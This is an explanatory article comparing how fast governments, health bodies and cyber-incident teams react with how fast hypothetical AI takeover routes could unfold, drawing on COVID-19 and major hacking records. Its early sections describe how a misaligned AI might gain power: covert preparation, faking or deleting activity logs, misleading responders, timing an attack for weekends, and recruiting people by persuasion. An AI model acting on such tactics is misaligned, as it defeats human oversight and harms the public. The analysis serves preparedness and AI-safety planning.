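# Government and institutional reaction times compared with the speed of AI takeover routes

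## The question, the routes and how reaction time is measured

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain power over human affairs that people cannot take back. Most of the writing on it is about whether it could happen and why an AI would attempt it. A narrower question is whether, if a takeover began, the people responsible for dealing with emergencies would notice it, understand it and act before it was too late. Answering that requires knowing how long a takeover would take and how long institutions would take to respond, and both are hard to determine.

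Accounts of AI takeover usually start with a misaligned AI, meaning a system that tends to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers, its users or society at large intend. It need not be malicious or conscious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that more than 100 experts worked on, describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Such a failure matters little in a weak system, but a very capable one could come into conflict with people who try to correct it or switch it off, because they would get in the way of whatever goal it had learnt.

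Bengio and colleagues use the term loss of control for scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". For this to happen, a system must be able to undermine human control and tend to use that ability harmfully, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A House of Lords Library briefing distinguishes this active loss of control from passive loss, in which people stop exercising oversight because the AI's decisions have become too opaque, complex or fast to follow. The takeover routes all involve active loss, but passive loss still matters because people who no longer follow what a system does will be slow to notice that it has changed.

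Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, reviewed other definitions of loss of control and found no agreement on several points, including whether people could regain control afterwards. They propose three degrees: a "deviation" that is easy to contain, a "bounded" loss that people can contain, possibly with great sacrifice, and a "strict" loss that is permanent. Reversibility matters most for reaction time, because people face no deadline for responding to an event they can always undo.

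Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible; others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems showed early signs of those capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. That judgement goes out of date quickly, because by their account the length of task that AI agents can carry out alone had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

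### The three routes

A takeover route is the main way a misaligned AI would gain power. Holden Karnofsky sketches three in his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. On a cyber-led route, the AI breaks into computer systems around the world until it can disable or control most other people's equipment. On a weapons-led route, it develops something destructive enough to overpower human armies, such as a biological weapon. On a persuasion-led route, it deceives people, threatens them or makes them honest offers until enough of them act for it, perhaps by renting property and servers in their own names, which would make the operation hard for the authorities to spot.

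Karnofsky argues that AIs not much cleverer than people could be dangerous if there were enough of them and they worked together. On his assumptions, whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. But he takes it as given that the copies would work together against humanity, and leaves the reasons for later. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the rest of the essay and still see little to worry about.

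The routes can mix. An AI might fake its activity records for long enough to recruit allies, then use them to threaten people in power and so acquire military resources. Expert surveys also tend to group the relevant capabilities together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts cyber-offence, weapons development and persuasion in one category, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", which also covers misuse by people. Sorting scenarios by their main means is therefore a simplification, but it is useful because the institutions are separate. Different people watch for computer intrusions and for outbreaks, and hardly anyone has the job of watching for persuasion.

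### Preparation, action and the point of no return

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) divides a takeover into a covert preparation phase and an overt implementation phase. During preparation, the AI gathers access, resources or allies and tries not to attract notice. During implementation, it uses what it has gathered, and the effects become visible. The Cold Takes essay compares a takeover to a revolution, whose supporters mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks and wait until they see a real chance of winning. There may be warning signs, but the shift to fighting can come quickly.

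Nobody knows how long preparation would last. Much of the literature describes a system that improves itself fast and strikes soon after. In contrast, *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, published by the Institute of Art and Ideas, argues that a system that does not age can be patient and may benefit from waiting. Waiting is also risky for the system, because developers replace their models and may catch one that is hiding something. A long preparation phase helps the defenders only if they detect something during it. If a takeover takes ten years but people notice only the last month of it, they have at most a month to respond.

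The deadline is the point of no return, the moment after which no available response would restore human control. It may come well before anything that looks like a takeover. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* gives an example in which AI persuasion tools make politics so factional that nobody can get governments to take the risk seriously any more, although no AI is yet very capable at anything else. His test is looser than the one used here, since he counts the point as passed once people working on AI risk can no longer reduce it much. He grants that influence may also be lost gradually over years, in which case any single date is an approximation. A single date is fairly accurate for the release of a pathogen but only rough for persuasion, so any duration given for the persuasion route should have wide error bars.

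In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma describes a scale of five severity levels for loss of control. The step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. At level 3, several warning signals may be converging, but intervention still works. At level 4, the system may already be concealing its behaviour and working against its safeguards. In practice, it will be hard to tell the two levels apart, because concealment is one of the signs of level 4.

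### Four stages of a response

An office fire shows how an institution's response divides into stages. Suppose a waste bin catches fire at 2.00 a.m. The smoke detector sounds at 2.03. A guard goes up to look, because most alarms are false, and finds flames at 2.06. She calls the fire brigade at 2.07, and by 2.17 a crew is spraying water on the fire.

The three minutes before the alarm are detection time, from the start of the harmful process to the first signal that someone notices. The guard's three-minute check is recognition time, from that signal to a correct understanding of what is happening and who or what is behind it. Her minute before the call is decision time, which ends with an authorised order to act. The last ten minutes are effect time, from the order to the moment it changes events. Reaction time is the sum of recognition, decision and effect time, here fourteen minutes. It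 excludes detection time because an institution cannot react to something it has not noticed.

If the building can't be saved after 2.20, the crew has three minutes to spare. If the guard had taken ten minutes to do her check, the crew would have arrived too late to save it, even with the same alarm and fire engine.

A sprinkler head avoids most of this because it opens at a set temperature, without anyone having to be woken. It does occasionally flood an office. Its opening is a pre-authorised response, an action that a named person or an automatic system may take on a set trigger without a new decision from above.

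Planners for AI emergencies use similar stages. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists detection, verification, response and recovery, which is close to the cycle that the US standards agency NIST sets out for computer-security teams. Neither list has a separate stage for deciding what to do. That makes sense for a technician with standing permission to unplug a machine, but a government weighing whether to cut off a national network may spend longer on the decision than on any other stage.

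Gruetzemacher would use automatic circuit-breakers, modelled on trading halts and emergency reactor shutdowns, mainly for accidental loss of control. Against an AI that works to undermine human control, he recommends escalating through deliberate, authorised steps, which in the worst class of incident end with switching off power supplies. He keeps humans in charge of these decisions, even though he concedes that some incidents could move faster than people can decide, because an automatic system that blacked out a country by mistake would do terrible harm. He also warns that the danger would return if containment were relaxed before someone had removed the threat. An order that only delays a takeover by an afternoon may therefore have no lasting effect.

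Five kinds of body have records worth comparing with the takeover routes, and their powers differ a good deal.

| Body | What it can do | What it usually waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Incident-response teams | Cut machines off a network, cancel passwords, restore systems from backups | Evidence of an intrusion, and someone with authority over the affected systems |
| Public-health bodies | Track cases, isolate the sick, close public places, organise vaccination | Laboratory confirmation, and often a minister |
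| Regulators | Demand information, order a product off the market, impose fines | Legal grounds that would survive a challenge |
| Legislatures | Create powers, offences and budgets that do not yet exist | Drafting, debate and a majority |
| Militaries | Use force, seize or destroy equipment | Identification of the opponent, and political orders or standing rules |

Institutions that act faster tend to have narrower reach. A company's incident-response team may act within minutes, but only on the company's own machines, while a legislature may need years to change the rules for everybody. The UK's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government had published no bill when the House of Lords Library prepared its briefing for a debate in January 2026. Bodies using powers they already hold therefore handle most of the response to an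 emergency, and a legislature contributes largely through what it did beforehand.

### The timing condition

In 1999 the security writer Winn Schwartau introduced an approach he called Time Based Security. Its core is one inequality:

P > D + R

P is the time the defences last, D is detection time and R is reaction time. A defence works if P > D + R, meaning that it lasts longer than people need to notice the attack and stop it. It doesn't have to be unbreakable, and Schwartau thinks that no defence is.

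His example is a jewellery shop. A hammer breaks the window at once, so P is zero. The alarm detects the break-in within a second. The alarm system then calls the police (20 seconds), the police check that the call is real (20 seconds), they radio a car (20 seconds), and the car drives to the shop (one to four minutes). Robbers who plan for the fastest response give themselves two minutes. The shop is exposed for D + R, which is 121 seconds in the fastest case, and the owner has to ask how much a thief can carry off in that time.

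If the jewels are instead in a safe that takes four minutes to cut open, P is 240 seconds. With the car a minute away, D + R is 121 seconds, and the car arrives about two minutes before the thieves can open the safe. With the same safe and the car four minutes away, D + R is 301 seconds, and the thieves have been gone for a minute when the car arrives.

The condition is easier to apply to a takeover after a small rearrangement. Start the clock when the harmful process starts, and let P be the point of no return. Detection at D leaves an available time of P − D, and subtracting D from both sides of Schwartau's inequality gives

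P − D > R

or, in words, available time must exceed reaction time. For the office fire that is 17 minutes against 14. A minute saved in detection is worth exactly as much as a minute saved in reaction, so the sensible place to look for savings is whichever stage is longest.

That stage seldom involves technology. Schwartau also works through an attack on a company network in which detection takes 10 seconds, notifying someone takes two minutes, that person needs five minutes to reach a place where he can act, and the repair takes two minutes. Notification and travel take up seven of the nine minutes and ten seconds. These figures are optimistic, since he mentions notification times as long as 64 hours, which is the time from 5 p.m. on Friday to 9 a.m. on Monday. He proposes agreeing on a policy in advance, so that under condition A the administrator carries out reaction B and calls management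 afterwards.

*When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) opens with a case in which detection took almost no effort but the defence still failed. Early on Monday 17 February 2014, the co-pilot of an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa to Rome told ground control that he had hijacked the aircraft and was flying to Geneva. He landed at 6.02. The Swiss Air Force provided no escort because it did not operate before 8.00 on weekdays, during lunch breaks or at weekends.

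The condition fits a safe better than an intelligent opponent. A safe's four minutes are the same on any night, but an AI could choose to begin on a Sunday, delete the records that detection relies on, or give the responders a false explanation to delay their recognition of the attack. The attacker would then partly control all three terms of the inequality. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering methods to AI, identifies a further difficulty. A controller that is much slower than the system it controls cannot wait for feedback and has to act on predictions, and predictions about a fast, complex AI may well be bad. For similar reasons, *Who Can Say No?* (2026) treats time as a condition of meaningful human control, alongside authority and independent oversight. Anyone with the authority to intervene must be able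 to do so while it can still change the outcome.

### What a delay costs when the harm grows

Schwartau's condition treats the outcome as all or nothing. Many harmful processes instead get steadily bigger while people deliberate. If a process doubles in size every T days, then a delay of d days multiplies it by

2^(d/T)

If an outbreak has 100 cases and doubles every four days, an order to isolate the sick that comes twelve days late allows three doublings, to 800 cases. The growth during a delay depends on the ratio of the delay, d, to the doubling time, T. An hour's delay adds less than one per cent to this outbreak, but it multiplies the number of computers infected by a worm that doubles every ten minutes by 64.

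The formula also gives the time available to respond. If the process has size N when someone detects it and the response can cope up to size M, the available time is T × log₂(M/N), where T is the doubling time. Suppose health workers can trace and isolate up to 1,600 cases. If they detect the outbreak at 100 cases, they have four doublings, or sixteen days. Because the available time grows only logarithmically with capacity, hiring twice as many health workers raises the limit to 3,200 cases but adds just one doubling time, or four days. Detecting the outbreak at 50 cases adds the same four days, probably for less money.

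The formula applies only to the early part of a process, because doubling stops when an outbreak runs short of people to infect or a worm runs short of machines. It would apply to an AI that copies itself onto more and more servers, for as long as it finds new ones, but not to a campaign to win over a dozen well-placed officials, which does not grow by doubling.

### Two kinds of evidence

Past emergencies leave records of how institutions reacted. COVID-19, for example, left dated reports, orders and case counts, so historians who disagree about when institutions recognized the threat have a sequence of events to argue about. But the records are patchy. In a public database of security breaches, Farhang and Grossklags found 1,795 incidents of hacking or malicious software, of which 150 had an exact figure for the time to discovery and five had one for how long the thieves took to extract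 the data. Past emergencies such as pandemics also differ from an AI takeover because an AI could deliberately mislead the people monitoring it, while a virus cannot.

No AI takeover has happened, so the evidence on how fast one could proceed comes from scenarios, experiments on parts of a route, and analogies with human hackers, epidemics and propaganda. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a simulation in which a more intelligent AI wastes less time on unproductive search but still has to wait for physical experiments and other essential tests. Progress therefore has a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence removes. The paper puts significant breakthroughs on a scale of months to years, but makes an exception for an AI that bypasses the authorisation steps and acts as soon as it has control. The reasoning is sound,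 but the minimum depends on which tests the paper assumes an AI could not skip, and a simulation cannot check that assumption.

This gives the two sets of numbers different kinds of uncertainty. Public-health response times can range from days to months because real outbreaks differ, and more records would describe that range better. Estimates for a takeover route can range from days to decades because people disagree about what AI will be able to do, and collecting more scenarios does not narrow the range. A gap of a few days between a scenario and an institution's record therefore means very little, but a gap between minutes and years may remain even if both figures contain large errors.

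Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each step in a path to catastrophe needs separate support, and that evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest. For example, an experiment may show an AI breaking into a network within an hour without measuring how long the AI would then take to turn that access into power that people cannot take back.

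## Outbreak records and the timing of public-health responses

In May 2020, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) called for an independent review of the response to COVID-19. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response published its review a year later as *COVID-19: Make it the Last Pandemic* (2021). The panel used published studies, interviews and WHO's internal correspondence to build a chronology from December 2019 to the end of March 2020. Its members concede that they have the benefit of hindsight, which affects their judgments of the response more than the dates in the chronology.

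### From a hospital sample to a global alarm

Later tests identified 41 COVID-19 patients among people admitted to hospitals in Wuhan, China, from 16 December 2019 onwards. On 24 December, doctors sent a private laboratory a sample from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to the usual treatments. On 30 December, the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown origin. A business publication reported one of the notices the next morning. By the end of that day, WHO had received the news by email from Taiwan's disease-control agency, through software that scans public sources for signs of outbreaks, and through its office in China.

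The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus on 2 January, and WHO alerted every government on 5 January. The same day, a Shanghai laboratory submitted a complete sequence to a public database, but it did not become visible until 11 January.

Working out how the disease spread took longer. WHO warned that it might pass between people, but until 19 January continued to report that definitive evidence was lacking. Chinese experts confirmed human-to-human transmission on national television on 20 January, and Wuhan went into lockdown three days later. WHO's Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, met on 22 and 23 January to consider whether the outbreak was a "public health emergency of international concern", WHO's highest alert, but its members could not agree. They met again a week later, and WHO's director-general declared the emergency on 30 January,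 when 18 countries outside China had a total of 98 cases.

The genome became public 11 days after the first report to WHO on 31 December, the committee met after 22 days and the declaration came after 30. The panel's companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), shows that national governments then moved at very different speeds.

| Place | Action | Date in 2020 | Days after 31 December |
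|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | Emergency operations centre running | By 4 January | 4 |
| Singapore | Task force across ministries | 22 January | 22 |
| Wuhan, China | Lockdown | 23 January | 23 |
| Italy | Strict national measures | 10 March | 70 |
| Brazil | First closures of schools and businesses | About 12 March | 72 |
| United States | National emergency | 13 March | 73 |
| United Kingdom | Lockdown | 23 March | 83 |
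| New Zealand | Lockdown | 25 March | 85 |

These actions are not equivalent, since setting up a task force doesn't restrict people's movement as a lockdown does. The last column also makes New Zealand's response look worse than it was. New Zealand reported its first case on 28 February and locked down 26 days later, while Italy took 39 days to lock down after its first reported cases. The United States declared an emergency 52 days after its first positive test. In the first week of March, the American epidemic was doubling every 2.68 days, and at that rate a week's delay multiplies the number of cases by about six.

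### Which stage took longest

The British response can be divided into the four stages as follows.

| Interval | Days | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital admissions to first sample sent for analysis (16 to 24 December) | 8 | Detection |
| Sample to public confirmation of spread between people (24 December to 20 January) | 27 | Recognition |
| Confirmation to WHO's emergency declaration (20 to 30 January) | 10 | Decision, at WHO |
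| Declaration to UK lockdown (30 January to 23 March) | 53 | Recognition and decision, in Britain |
| Lockdown to peak infection risk in English care homes (31 March to 20 April, depending on region) | 8 to 28 | Effect |

Eight days is a minimum for detection, because people are infected before they go to hospital and nobody knows when the first person caught this virus. The Independent Panel expects that date to remain unknown for some time, possibly years.

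Laboratory work was quick in the recognition stage. Scientists had most of the genome nine days after the doctors sent their sample. A virus cannot falsify its genome, but people can hide information about an outbreak. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology for US legislators, covers episodes in which Chinese authorities tried to discipline people who publicly shared information about the epidemic.

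SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, was also hard to detect, though nobody intended this, because people without symptoms could spread it. Early screening looked for symptoms and recent travel to Wuhan, so it could miss them, and the low case count reassured the screeners. By contrast, SARS, a related disease that broke out in 2003, spread to 29 countries, territories and areas but caused only 8,096 cases, because patients did not pass it on until several days after they showed symptoms.

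The Independent Panel proposes that governments assume a new respiratory disease passes between people unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise. This rule would have saved much of the recognition time, because governments could have acted on WHO's alert of 5 January, fifteen days before the confirmation. It would also cause some false alarms over diseases that turn out not to spread. The panel also thinks that the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. If so, eight of WHO's ten days were avoidable.

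The longest interval by far came after the alarm. Most governments did little for weeks, and the panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Its analysis suggests that governments failed to recognize the threat or did not know how to respond, and that they also chose to wait because they thought waiting would do them less harm than acting on uncertain evidence.

How Britain's 53 days should be divided between recognition and decision is debatable. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, which covers political decision-making, gives 13 March as the date when the scale of the epidemic became clear. By then, officials could see that there were several times more cases than they had estimated. On this reading, of the 78 days from WHO's alert to the decision to lock down, recognition took 68 and the decision took ten. If recognition should instead date from WHO's declaration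 on 30 January, it took 25 days and the decision took 53.

Pym reports in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment* that the Inquiry found the policy of containing the virus had failed by 12 March. The government's scientific experts did not know how widely the virus was spreading, so they did not advise a change. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want the UK to be the first country to give up on containment, and preferred to wait for WHO.

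The second wave gives a cleaner measure of decision time, because by autumn 2020 governments knew what the virus was and had six months' experience of responding to it. Advisers told the Welsh government on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and its two-week "firebreak" began 18 days later, on 23 October. The Inquiry found that the UK government and the Northern Ireland Executive were also slow to act that autumn, but in Scotland quick local measures avoided a nationwide lockdown.

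In late 2020 the Alpha variant, a more transmissible form of the virus, spread across the UK, and all four governments again waited to act until infections had reached critical levels. A mutating virus is the closest parallel in this record to an opponent that adapts, but mutation is undirected, so a variant could not choose when to spread as an AI might choose when to act.

### What a week cost England

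In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 should have begun a week earlier. It found that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England alone during the first wave, up to 1 July 2020. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that this would have been a 48% reduction, based on modelling from 2021.

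The figure comes from epidemiologists at Imperial College London, and it matches the results of Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*. Their model divides the population by age, treats care homes separately and moves people from susceptible to infected to recovered, hospitalised or dead. They fitted it separately to each of England's seven health-service regions, using deaths, hospital admissions, test results and antibodies in donated blood. The trend in the model's transmission rate can change on the dates when the government changed its policy. Once the model reproduced what had happened, they changed the date of the lockdown and ran it again.

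The model estimates 48,600 first-wave deaths with the lockdown on its actual date, 25,600 with a lockdown a week earlier, and 132,800 with one a week later. The difference between the first two is the Inquiry's 23,000, although the rounded figures make it a fall of 47%. The uncertainty range on the estimate for the earlier lockdown is 15,900 to 38,400 deaths, so the fall might have been as large as two-thirds or as small as a fifth.

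Even a two-thirds reduction in deaths is less than the doubling formula predicts. Neil Ferguson, one of the model's authors, told The London Economic that the epidemic was doubling every three to four days between 13 and 23 March. If it doubled every three and a half days, it grew fourfold in a week, so locking down a week earlier should have cut deaths by 75%.

Part of the explanation is probably that the spread of the virus was already slowing before the lockdown. The government asked people with a cough or a fever to isolate from 12 March and advised everyone to reduce social contact from 16 March, and many people had begun to keep apart before they were advised to. Growth had therefore already slowed in the week that Knock and colleagues removed. Ferguson's doubling time may describe an earlier stage of the epidemic, because cases and hospital admissions lag behind infections.

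*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* supports this explanation. The researchers used confirmed cases in England to estimate what would have happened if both voluntary distancing and the lockdown had started earlier. They estimated 74% fewer cases by 1 June if both had started one week earlier, and 93% fewer if both had started two weeks earlier. The formula gives 75% and 94%. For the one-week shift, they also estimated 34,000 fewer deaths and a lockdown of 35 days instead of 69. The formula therefore works when the whole response moves, but it overstates the benefit of moving only a government order that arrives after people have started to protect themselves.

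Care homes probably account for some of the rest. They had 28% of the deaths by 1 August, and Knock and colleagues found that transmission inside them kept rising after the lockdown had cut it everywhere else. Infection risk for residents peaked on 31 March in London and as late as 20 April in the East of England. Staff and residents cannot avoid close contact, so an order to the general public does little to stop an outbreak that has already started in a home. An earlier order would have kept the virus out of some homes but would not have changed the course of outbreaks in the others.

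Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reports that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson object to the estimate and accuse the Inquiry of presenting speculative modelling as settled history. They argue that the model's assumptions cannot be tested and that people were already cutting their contacts before 23 March. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) complains that the Inquiry ignored peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduce deaths at all.

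Heneghan and Jefferson are right that nobody can check the figure of 23,000. It depends, for instance, on the assumption that people would have obeyed a lockdown just as well a week earlier, when fewer of them knew anyone who had died. Voluntary distancing is a weaker objection, since the model is fitted to data that include its effects and gives a smaller benefit than simple doubling would. The direction of the result looks sound, but the exact number deserves little confidence. The figure also covers only the first wave, and Knock and colleagues warn that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also come earlier.

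In their model, keeping the lockdown for two extra weeks would have prevented about 8,300 deaths by early December, roughly a third of what starting it one week earlier would have prevented. An institution that must issue one order for a whole country will also act later in some regions' epidemics than in others. The epidemic began about two weeks earlier in London and the South East than elsewhere. A further week's delay would have raised deaths by 117% in London but by 248% in the North East and Yorkshire, where the virus still had more room to grow, though the second estimate is very uncertain.

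### Countries that acted sooner on the same information

WHO alerted every government on the same day, and the genome became available to all of them at the same time. Thailand had its emergency operations centre running by 4 January, nine days before it confirmed its first case. Viet Nam's deputy prime minister ordered an urgent action plan on 16 January, and the country set up a single chain of command from the national government down to the villages. Britain first made a request to the general public 68 days after the Thai centre opened, when it asked people with symptoms to isolate.

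Setting up an operations centre is only a start, and it would be fairer to compare what officials could do by March. According to the Independent Panel, South Korea was running 20,000 tests a day by the start of that month, with kits from five local manufacturers. It relied on testing, tracing contacts and isolating the infected, and did not order people to stay at home. British ministers had too few tests to see how far the virus had spread. Both governments had received the same warnings from abroad, but South Korea could find out much faster how the virus was spreading at home.

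South Korea had learnt from a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, which killed 38 people there and cost the country billions of dollars in lost tourism and emergency spending. Most of the governments that acted against COVID-19 in January 2020 had been through SARS or MERS. The countries hit by SARS had set up command structures with defined tiers and central health agencies, so they had settled in advance who would make decisions. Britain also had plans, which were widely believed to be good. Formal preparedness scores did not predict which countries would do well, and the United States had the highest score on one leading index.

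The Independent Panel reviewed 28 countries and found that those which recognised the threat early and responded comprehensively fared much better than those which waited. It chose countries with the best, middling and worst death rates, so the contrast is sharper than a random selection would give. The countries also differed in many ways besides speed. Still, the dates show that information was available while the slow governments waited. These governments lacked recent experience of the harm caused by ignoring such information. No government has experienced a loss of control over AI, so none could draw on an equivalent of SARS.

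### Eleven months to a vaccine

Vaccine developers began work on 11 January 2020, the day the genome became public. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is a non-profit fund that governments and foundations launched in 2017 for such outbreaks. It was sponsoring candidates from Moderna and Oxford University when the world had fewer than 600 known cases, which puts the date at about 23 January, a week before WHO declared an emergency. CEPI had no money set aside for manufacturing, so it borrowed from its core budget.

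According to the Inquiry, the UK became the first country to approve a Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Vaccines usually take eight to ten years. Decades of earlier work on HIV, Ebola and cancer vaccines had prepared the technology, and regulators adopted emergency procedures to speed up the trials. The remaining time was mostly effect time, because trials have to wait for volunteers to be exposed to the virus and factories have to make the doses. Even by May 2021, when the Independent Panel reported, fewer than one in a hundred people in low-income countries had received a dose.

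Eleven months is fast for developing a vaccine, but an unchecked epidemic can spread much faster. If cases doubled every three and a half days, a single case would reach everyone on Earth in 33 doublings, or less than four months. No real epidemic doubles that steadily for so long, but the calculation shows why a vaccine could help only the countries that had slowed the virus by other means. If the response to a misaligned AI depended on inventing a new technical defence, it would have the same weakness, unless the defenders could contain the AI while they worked.

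### Forty-one smaller outbreaks

COVID-19 was a single, extreme event. Since 2021, public-health researchers have promoted a standard for timing the response to any outbreak, called 7-1-7. Health workers should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible authority within one more day, and complete seven early actions within another seven days. These actions include investigating the outbreak, confirming its cause in a laboratory, treating patients safely and setting up a body to coordinate the response.

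In *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023) applied the measure to 41 events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Most were disease outbreaks in people, though a few involved animals or chemical poisoning.

| Step | Target | Median | Range | Events that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
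| Detection | 7 days | 6 days | 0 to 157 days | 54% |
| Notification | 1 day | 0 days | 0 to 24 days | 71% |
| Early response | 7 days | 8 days | 0 to 72 days | 49% |
| All three | | | | 27% |

The median times are respectable, and in 80% of the events someone took a first action within a day of notification, but some events took far longer. One outbreak went unnoticed for 157 days, and in another the early actions took 72 days. West Africa's Ebola epidemic, which began in 2013, was a more extreme case. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of Thailand, recounts that doctors misdiagnosed Ebola for months, that the coordinated response did not begin immediately even after they had identified it, and that more than 11,000 people died.

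Speed also varied with the kind of disease. Six of the eleven outbreaks of viral haemorrhagic fever, a group of often deadly infections that includes Lassa fever, met all three targets. None of the ten outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles did, and the early response to them took a median of 31 days. Health workers seem to respond faster to diseases that frighten them than to familiar ones, though with so few events in each group the difference could have other causes.

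Bochner and colleagues asked officials what had delayed them. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. The main obstacles to response were too little money or staff to start, slow laboratory confirmation, and shortages of medicines or protective equipment. Many delays in notification and response arose in districts and provinces, the levels between the clinic that detected the problem and the ministry that could fund a response.

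Once the seven actions are complete, a response is under way but the outbreak may still be uncontrolled, so these figures leave out much of the effect time. WHO has since adopted 7-1-7 as a target in its work programme, and researchers have applied it to events as recent as mid-2025 in Cambodia and Liberia. More such studies would show whether the longest delays are getting shorter.

They would not correct a bias in the sample. The five countries chose which events to include, partly according to whether they had the data, and they could only include outbreaks that someone had noticed. This may not matter much for natural diseases, since an outbreak large enough to threaten a country eventually fills its hospitals. But a misaligned AI in its preparation phase would be trying to avoid detection, so the median of six days does not indicate how soon anyone would detect it. The delays after detection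 are more likely to carry over, because officials would still have to find money, staff and someone with the authority to act.

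## Cyber incident records and how long detection and repair take

People who break into computer networks hide on purpose, and some adapt when defenders respond, so they resemble a misaligned AI more closely than a disease outbreak does. Records of their intrusions show how long defenders take to find such an opponent and then to repair thousands of separate machines.

### Five incidents, stage by stage

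Large organisations use Orion, a program made by SolarWinds, to monitor their networks. According to SolarWinds' timeline, intruders entered its systems in September 2019, and customers began to receive altered Orion updates on 26 March 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed one. In June the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems before anyone had noticed it. The security firm FireEye uncovered the operation because it was one of the victims. It announced that it had been breached on 8 December 2020 and publicly traced the breach to Orion on 13 December, 262 days after the first altered update went out.

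The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of US civilian federal networks, issued an emergency directive the same day. Agencies had until noon on 14 December to disconnect or switch off affected copies of Orion. This stopped further damage through Orion but did not remove intruders who had already moved elsewhere in a network, as they had at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. In March 2021 CISA's acting director estimated that full recovery could take up to 18 months.

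Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state-backed group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water companies. Microsoft and several allied governments exposed it on 24 May 2023 and dated its activity to mid-2021. On 7 February 2024, US agencies reported that it had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. They concluded that the group was holding this access to disrupt services in a crisis. This is the closest thing in the public record to the preparation phase of a takeover. In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, cleaned hundreds of small routers that the group was using. By November 2024 researchers reported that it was rebuilding its network, an example of the relapse that Gruetzemacher warns about.

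WannaCry and NotPetya were much more conspicuous. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that WannaCry later exploited. On 17 March and again on 28 April, the health service's IT body in England told hospitals to install it. The outbreak began on 12 May, 59 days after the fix, and disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts. NHS England declared a major incident at 4 p.m. that day and stood it down a week later. At about the time of the declaration, roughly seven hours into the outbreak, a security researcher registered an internet address he had found in the malicious code. No institution had ordered this and he did not know what it would do, but it worked as an off switch.

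NotPetya, which relied partly on the same flaw, struck on 27 June 2017, 105 days after the fix was released. It wrecked machines across the world within hours. The shipping company Maersk needed about two hours to disconnect its global network, and then ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers.

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that developers had built into a huge number of products to record what the software does. The flaw dated from 2013. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported it privately to the volunteers who maintain Log4j on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December. The volunteers released a fix by 10 December, but it was incomplete, and further releases followed that month. CISA gave federal agencies until 24 December to address the flaw, then issued an emergency directive on 17 December that moved the deadline forward by a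 day and added other requirements. The US panel that later investigated the flaw expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer, because many organisations did not know which of their products contained Log4j.

| Incident | Time before the public alarm | Alarm to first containment step | Alarm to governments naming the attacker | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | 262 days | Same day | 123 days | Up to 18 months (estimate) |
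| Volt Typhoon | About 2 years; at least 5 at some victims | Same day (public advice) | Same day | Attackers rebuilding 18 months later |
| WannaCry | Hours | Same day | About 7 months | 7 days for the NHS emergency |
| NotPetya | Hours | About 2 hours at Maersk | 233 days | 10 days at Maersk |
| Log4Shell | At least 8 days of attempted attacks | 1 day; 8 days to the emergency directive | No single attacker | A decade or longer (estimate) |

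Once alerted to an incident, these institutions made their first decisions far faster than most governments did in February 2020. Somebody already had the authority to disconnect a machine, and doing so harmed nobody outside the organisation. The delays came in detecting the incidents and in carrying out the response once it was ordered.

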